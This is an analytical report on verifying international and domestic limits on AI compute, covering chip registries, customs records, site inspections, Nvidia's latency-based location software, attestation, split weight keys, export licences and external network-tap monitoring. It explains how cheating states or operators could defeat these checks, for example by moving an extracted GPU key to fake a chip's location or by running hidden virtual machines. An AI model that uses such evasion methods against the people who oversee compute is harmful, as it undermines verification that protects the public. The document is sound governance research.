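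Violations are most likely on machines that don't produce attestation reports, so a regulator enforcing a limit on AI activity needs a list of every relevant chip, including those whose owners would rather not disclose them. Attestation can't provide that list, because a chip signs a report only when someone who knows about it can send it a challenge.

Scher and Thiergart recommend locating each AI chip at some starting point, such as the factory, and tracking it from there, instead of searching for secret data centres. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, whereas a covert data centre may be hard to detect, and improvements in distributed training will let many smaller sites work as one.

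### Sales and customs records

Nvidia's sales records are the obvious place to begin, because the chipmaker knows what it has shipped and to whom. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that a global team evaluates potential sales, investigates customers and looks for red flags (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

A sales record identifies a chip's first buyer, but the chip may end up elsewhere. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that, at the same hearing, Huang conceded that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senators asked him about Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore that press reports have linked to possible diversion. Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia was still investigating what happened to the chips it sold to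 the company.

Governments already collect customs records, so a treaty could draw on them from the start. But customs declarations generally give the type, quantity and value of goods, not the serial number of each GPU inside a server. They would be useful for checking totals, such as whether a country's recorded imports roughly match what Nvidia says it shipped there. They are least reliable for smuggled chips, which smugglers either declare as something else or don't declare at all.

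Even a perfect record of where chips are would not show who uses them. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, referred to reports that Chinese developers work remotely on advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). An inventory of locations would show nothing wrong with those chips. The US Commerce Department has new rules on remote access, which Nvidia says it is implementing worldwide. An inventory for AI governance would need to record each chip's user as well as its owner.

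### A registry of chips

A registry would hold a serial number, location and owner for every AI chip, and owners would have to update it after each sale or move. The closest equivalent in American law would be the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026, but Congress has not passed the act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that this version lets the Commerce Department record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip but doesn't require it to. Rehman has no legal training, but quotes the bill at length and makes a good case that these records could later help to verify a treaty.

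The bill's main requirement is a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the options may include on-site audits, location trackers and legal attestations. A legal attestation is a person's formal statement, not evidence from the chip, so it would add little protection against a company willing to lie. The office expects the law to require ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. They would work on regulations, licences, unlicensed exporters and reports, so they seem unlikely to inspect many foreign data centres.

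The bill applies to chips that companies export or move within foreign countries. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, so a rival state could not use the records to check American AI companies. A registry for a treaty would have to include every party's domestic chips, which is a much bigger political step.

Supporters hope to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, whose final text Rehman expected in December. On 3 December, Scott backed adding measures on chip sales to China to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). If the March version became law this month, the Commerce Department would have until December 2027 to require basic mechanisms. Stronger ones might not become compulsory until about the end of 2030.

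### Inspecting the sites

Physical inspection is the only one of these methods that needs no new technology and no trust in the chip. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure nobody removes any. They think governments could start immediately if the countries concerned let the inspectors in.

Counting the hardware is manageable. A site with 100,000 GPUs in servers of eight has 12,500 servers. If a team spent one minute on each, the count would take about 208 hours, or a little over five working weeks. After that, random sampling would be enough to check that the cameras and records were still accurate.

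Most inspectors currently work for the seller. Nvidia visits customers' sites after delivery to confirm that its products are still where they are allowed to be, and it said in November that it would keep doing so. No international body seems to count AI chips yet. The Chip Security Act would allow on-site audits as one option, but Rehman objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" ones. An operator who knows the date can move chips beforehand, so some visits have to be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections.

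Inspectors also need sales records or some other lead to find undeclared sites.

### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their GPUs and confirm the identity and location of each one for US government audits. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI hardware) outside the United States. The tool is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

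It covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if each has the computing power of two or three H100s, 100,000 of them equal at most about 2 percent of the 15 million H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's earlier count, and companies have bought many more chips since.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software judges location partly by latency, the time a message takes to travel. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a GPU responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 400 km there and back, so the GPU is no more than 200 km away. A GPU in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. An operator can delay a response but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a fast response can prove that a chip is near a given place, but a slow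 one cannot prove that it is far away.

The test locates the key, which can be separated from the chip. A smuggler who extracted a GPU's key could put it on a small computer in Singapore, which would answer every challenge on time while the GPU ran in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem for location checks. Hearn's objection applies here too, except that the forger is the chip's owner.

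Location software works best on chips that someone has already listed, because a smuggler has no reason to install it on an unlisted chip. If a listed chip stops responding, the regulator knows to ask why. The March bill would support this by requiring a report to the Commerce Department whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted.

A check in the hardware or firmware would be harder to avoid. The toughest option in the bill would make a GPU signal its location whenever it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such tracking "potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in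 writing, that the company could do it. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account easier to believe, at least for the simpler forms of tracking. Chips already in use are harder to track. Scher and Thiergart expect location checks to need new chips or an extra processor beside the old ones, and better protection against tampering.

### How complete the list has to be

No single record covers all the hardware, but comparing records may reveal errors. Suppose inspectors trace 400 chips through repair records and find 380 of them on the operator's list. The list then includes about 95 percent of the chips that go for repair. It could still omit many others, because an operator who was carefully hiding chips would not send them for repair.

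A better test starts with the number of chips produced. If factories have shipped a million chips, inspectors have located 960,000 and owners can prove that they scrapped 25,000, then 15,000 are missing. The inventory is 98.5 percent complete, but the missing chips are enough for three groups of 5,000, and Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of around that size might carry out a large training run together.

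The list is therefore good enough only if it misses fewer chips than a forbidden run would need. With 15 million H100 equivalents in the world, missing 1 percent would leave 150,000 uncounted. Nvidia's records, customs data and a few visits to customers are nowhere near that accurate today, and Huang told the Senate that no company can stop smuggling alone. A treaty that came into force soon would need evidence that does not depend on the chips, such as a site's electricity use.

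## When the operator is the party being checked

Even if every chip were listed and every server produced valid reports, a regulator would be in a weaker position than an iPhone user. Apple wants to receive the user's request, and it wants people to believe its privacy promise. An AI company that is breaking the rules would rather avoid scrutiny, and a state that is cheating on a treaty will work hard to deceive the inspectors.

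### Who holds each role

The table compares PCC with two governance schemes. Nobody has built either of those, so the last two columns describe one reasonable arrangement.

| Role | PCC on Apple's chips | PCC in Google's data centres | A domestic regulator's scheme | A treaty between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the software | Apple | Apple | The regulator | Both sides |
| Runs the log | Apple | Apple | An independent body | A body both sides accept, with each side as a witness |
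| Owns the machines | Apple | Google | AI companies and cloud providers | The state under inspection, or its companies |
| Holds the root keys | Apple | Intel, Nvidia and Google | Mostly Nvidia, Intel and AMD | Mostly the same American companies |
| Inspects | Outside researchers, and EY for the issuing of certificates | Outside researchers, once Apple gives them the promised access | The regulator's inspectors | The other side's inspectors or an international body |
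| Can refuse | The user's device | The user's device | Nobody, unless the law provides a way | Nobody, unless the treaty provides a way |

On its own chips, Apple holds four of the six roles. In Google's data centres, it holds only two.

A domestic regulator could go further and limit the AI company to owning the machines. This is harder under a treaty, because governments can give orders to companies on their territory. If the United States were under inspection, the owners of the machines and the holders of the root keys would answer to the same government. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* plans for this worst case by treating a government and all its domestic companies as one colluding party. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

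### Finding something to withhold

Unlike an iPhone, a regulator has no requests to withhold, so it needs another way to deny the operator something it wants.

An AI company's customers are the closest substitute for the iPhone in Apple's system, because they also send requests. A hospital's software could check the company's attestation before sending patient records, just as an iPhone does. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a personal essay from a MIRI fellowship, argues that governance should build on customers' demand for attestation. An auditor could request the same evidence that the customers' software checks.

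Customers would enforce only what they care about, mostly privacy. Few would pay to confirm that a safety filter examines their own requests, and someone planning to misuse a model would prefer a server without one. Governments could add to customers' pressure by buying only attested services. They could also require phone and browser makers to build in the check, much as browser makers forced certificate authorities to use public logs.

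No customer is involved when a company trains a model or uses one internally. Even a server that customers check may have spare capacity, and its hypervisor could start a second virtual machine that the attested one could not detect. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. One percent of that capacity, 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, would reach the strict limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in MIRI's draft treaty in about 116 days. Apple's approach in Google's data centres could help because Apple includes the host software in its evidence, which would let inspectors confirm that the host starts only approved virtual machines.

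A model's owner can withhold the weights. Gloria Z recommends that servers get the key to encrypted weights only after passing the check, which could work as follows:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and gives the operator the encrypted file.
2. When a server starts, it creates a temporary pair of keys. It puts the public one in its attestation report, together with a random number that the owner has just sent.
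3. The owner checks the report, encrypts the weights' key with the server's public key and sends it.
4. The server decrypts the weights in protected memory. It loses the key when it shuts down, so it must pass the check again next time.

This is a real refusal, and it suits an owner who does not trust the operator, such as a developer renting a foreign data centre. It achieves nothing when the owner and operator are the same company. It also cannot undo a leak, since a thief with a decrypted copy does not need the key.

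A regulator could hold part of the key that decrypts the model's weights. Suppose the key is 1011, the regulator's share is a random number, 1101, and the company's share is 0110. Comparing the shares digit by digit, and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, recovers the key. Neither share reveals anything about the key by itself, so the company would need the regulator's cooperation whenever a server started. But the company trained the model and may have kept an unencrypted copy of the weights. Splitting the key would therefore restrain the company only if training had also taken place on attested machines that never released the weights unencrypted.

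A more ambitious proposal would prevent a large training run from starting until every required party had signed. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari calls this one speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear what should happen if one party doesn't respond.

Export licences let a government withhold chips. A licence could require the buyer to provide attestation and admit inspectors, and a buyer who wants more chips next year would have a reason to comply. But if a company with 100,000 chips breaks the terms and loses its next order of 50,000, it still has 100,000 working chips. A licence also doesn't show what buyers do with their chips, and smugglers ignore licences altogether. Nvidia announced three senior compliance and security posts on about 1 December 2026, amid allegations that people were smuggling its GPUs.

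Export licences also have no effect on chips that stay in the country or that a rival makes for itself. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up the rival's own chip industry, while lenient ones are easy to evade. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could verify how buyers use exported chips, they could replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules, and chip companies could sell more.

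Some researchers would put the licence inside the chip. In one scheme from a RAND report, a GPU whose licence had expired would drop to 1 percent of its normal performance. This would give a regulator something like the iPhone's ability to refuse a server, even years after the chip was sold. The scheme would need further hardware development, and whoever issued the licences could cripple another country's data centres.

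A domestic regulator could more simply order cloud providers to cut off a customer. Providers already suspend accounts for other reasons, so this needs no new technology, but it does not affect an AI company that owns its data centres.

Each of two rival states would admit the other's inspectors only as long as its own inspectors had the same access. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that nuclear inspectors can presume the worst when a state refuses. This gives both sides a reason to keep granting access, but it does not stop a state from cheating at a site that inspectors never ask to see.

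Whether the threat of losing access is enough depends on the stakes. Cankaya uses a standard rule from research on covert attackers, which says that cheating does not pay when

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain.

If the gain from cheating is 10 and the loss from getting caught is 50, the chance of detection has to be above 20 percent to deter cheating. If the gain rises to 40, the chance has to be above 80 percent, and if the gain exceeds 50, even certain detection is not enough. Reciprocal access is therefore weakest as a deterrent when a state expects a secret training run to give it a decisive lead, because it may not mind losing access to its rival's data centres afterwards.

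### An operator with the machines and plenty of time

Apple owns PCC's original servers and could attack them, but it would gain little and risk a great deal, since it sells its devices partly on privacy. PCC's defences mainly have to stop intruders who get physical access to a few machines. A state violating a treaty may have thousands of machines to work on, with specialist laboratories and years to do it.

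Academic teams have defeated current attestation hardware when they had physical access to it.

Nvidia and other chip makers designed these protections mainly for cloud computing, and Ansari notes that confidential computing generally leaves sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. Commercial data centres rely on locked cages, cameras and guards to prevent those attacks, but under a treaty the party being checked employs the guards. It can also practise attacks in secret on its own copies of the equipment, as Cankaya points out, and use only those that have worked reliably.

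The consequences of a successful attack also differ. Someone who breaks into one PCC server can read the requests that reach it, whereas a state that breaks the attestation on one server can run a forbidden program there while the server reports an approved one. The state will want to do the same to every machine it needs.

Ansari argues that the protection needed depends on the adversary. Companies trying to avoid fees or paperwork would mostly look for software weaknesses, which existing features such as secure boot can in principle address. Well-funded criminals or other private groups might also physically attack selected chips. States can open and alter individual chips, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for them to do this to thousands. Ansari is more worried about a hidden change during design or manufacture, because it could affect a whole production run.

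The argument about scale is reasonable, but it depends on attacks staying slow. If a specialist team needed two days to alter one chip, ten teams would need 1,000 days to alter 5,000 chips. But if one team then found a method that any technician could repeat in ten minutes, ten technicians could alter all 5,000 in about two working weeks.

Ansari therefore asks for *tamper-evident* hardware, which doesn't have to withstand every attack as long as an attack leaves traces inspectors can find. Following the model of nuclear inspection, inspectors might cut open a random sample of chips or look for machines that don't match the registry. Apple's factory images and tamper switches are a small commercial version of the same idea.

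Evidence of tampering is useful only if someone finds it in time. If inspections happen every six months, a state could break a seal and finish a three-month training run before anyone noticed. Cankaya accepts seals as an extra layer but assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will watch the equipment continuously. He suggests choosing guards from diverse backgrounds.

### Root keys in American hands

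Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Google are all American, so the certificates behind most attestation reports lead back to companies under US law. China would have reason to worry, because the US government could order a company to certify false keys, which would make American data centres appear to obey a treaty they were breaking. It could also have a company revoke the certificates of Chinese machines, making an honest operator look guilty.

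Apple's rule of two independent roots of trust does not solve this problem, because one government may be able to give orders to both vendors. Google has the same difficulty with some of its other confidential machines. InfoQ (2026) reports that DigiCert provides a "neutral" check for them, but DigiCert is also American.

The present arrangement favours the United States. If Chinese data centres used Nvidia GPUs, American inspectors could trust Nvidia's keys and worry mainly about physical attacks. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would have to rely on a company that answers to the government they were checking. Putting a Chinese security chip in every American server would correct this imbalance, but American officials would probably suspect that the chip was being used to spy on them.

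After the United States lifted export restrictions on the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had backdoors, according to PC Gamer. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator also demanded documents. Nvidia denied the accusation, which does not establish that a backdoor existed, but the episode suggests how China would respond to a treaty that depended on Nvidia's keys.

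In Nvidia's August 2025 post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, chief security officer David Reber insists that the company's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. He argues that any such control would give hackers and hostile governments a single point of failure to exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. His main example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to provide strong encryption while keeping access for itself. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access undermined users' confidence. Reber also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

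These are strong objections to letting outsiders switch off a chip, and they apply directly to licences that expire inside the hardware. They are much weaker against attestation, which Nvidia already offers, because attestation cannot disable a GPU.

Nvidia's tracking software is harder to classify. Reber accepts optional software under the user's control, and a spokesperson described the tracking tool to Tom's Hardware as "customer-installed". The tool is no longer optional for some foreign cloud companies, though they may still install it themselves.

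Open chip designs might reduce the dependence on American companies. Gloria Z considers key provenance the hardest part of this hardware to accept, and points to OpenTitan and Caliptra, two public designs for security chips. Both sides could study the designs, but they would still need to confirm that the factory had followed them and that nobody had copied the keys. Part of that checking would be to compare a scan of a finished chip with its published design, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

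Cankaya doubts that rivals will ever trust the same advanced chip. Researchers have demonstrated a malicious change that adds no circuits, leaves the layout unchanged and is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and Cankaya reports that they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

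### Protected chips or outside monitors

The researchers disagree mostly about where to put the effort. Ansari wants to improve the chips and worries about time. Of the proposed mechanisms, attestation suits a domestic regulator best, while a treaty needs less mature mechanisms, such as counters that record how much computing a chip has done. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in January 2027, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments can demand new features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari expects that leverage to fade between 2032 and 2036.

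One of Ansari's reasons for caution is out of date. The taxonomy describes confidential computing as limited to single GPUs, but Asad and Grunseid have since run it on eight GPUs at once, though only within one server.

Gloria Z also favours protected chips, because they can show which program is running without exposing users' conversations, and companies already have a commercial reason to improve them. The essay describes the chips' security problems as numerous but fixable. But it concedes that a company gains little by defending its service against a hostile state, so commercial demand alone will probably not produce hardware good enough for a treaty.

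Cankaya would rather monitor existing chips from outside, using equipment that neither side has to take on trust:

1. Simple devices on the network cables copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers. They hash it and send only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The operator keeps the original data on site.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers inside the facility.
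4. Each side has its own computers there. They confirm that the data matches the hashes, repeat the AI work, and check whether it followed the rules.
5. A result leaves the facility only if both sides' computers agree.

The operator receives a copy of every outgoing signal so that it can check that the verifier's devices send out nothing else. A piece of fused glass fibre makes the copies, and both sides can examine it under a microscope. The hashes commit the operator to the evidence, as Apple's log entries do, but they come from a device outside the servers and so do not depend on Nvidia's or Intel's keys.

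The random checks can be sparse, like random checks of machines, because a cheater has to evade every one. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent, and to take weeks or months to install, which would be far quicker than waiting for new chips.

These are goals, however, and the complete system exists only as a design. Repeating a job works as a check only if the same inputs reliably give the same outputs, which may require changes to an AI company's software. Every monitored site also needs guards, and the system does not cover chips at undeclared sites.

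False alarms could be an even bigger problem. If inspectors ran a million checks a day and one in 100,000 failed because of a technical fault, they would have ten false alarms to investigate daily. A violation that caused an eleventh alarm might look like another fault. If inspectors treated every alarm as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse. Cankaya proposes extensive testing to learn what ordinary faults look like, followed by agreed stages of investigation, but has not yet worked out those stages.

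Gloria Z would add some outside checks too, including measuring power use and rerunning randomly chosen jobs. But Gloria Z thinks open hardware could eventually provide a chip that both sides trust, while Cankaya wants researchers to give that goal much lower priority. For a treaty that has to start soon, Cankaya has the better case, because nobody can quickly replace all the chips already in data centres.

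Baker and colleagues avoid depending on either approach. They propose six largely independent layers of evidence:

| Layer | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The most detailed view of what chips do | Suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Devices that intercept network traffic | Possible to add to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
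| Sensors, such as power meters | Possible to add to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Almost ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | One state may be able to do it alone | Hard for others to verify |

They keep chip features because these might eventually leave the smallest margin of error. They also expect that determined states could get around all three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

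An invented example shows the reason for having six layers. If each layer had a 40 percent chance of detecting a violation, independently of the others, all six together would detect it 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.6<sup>6</sup>). If a state defeated the three technical layers, the other three would still detect a violation 78 percent of the time. The true figures could be much lower, particularly in a country where whistleblowers risk prison and officials sit in on interviews.
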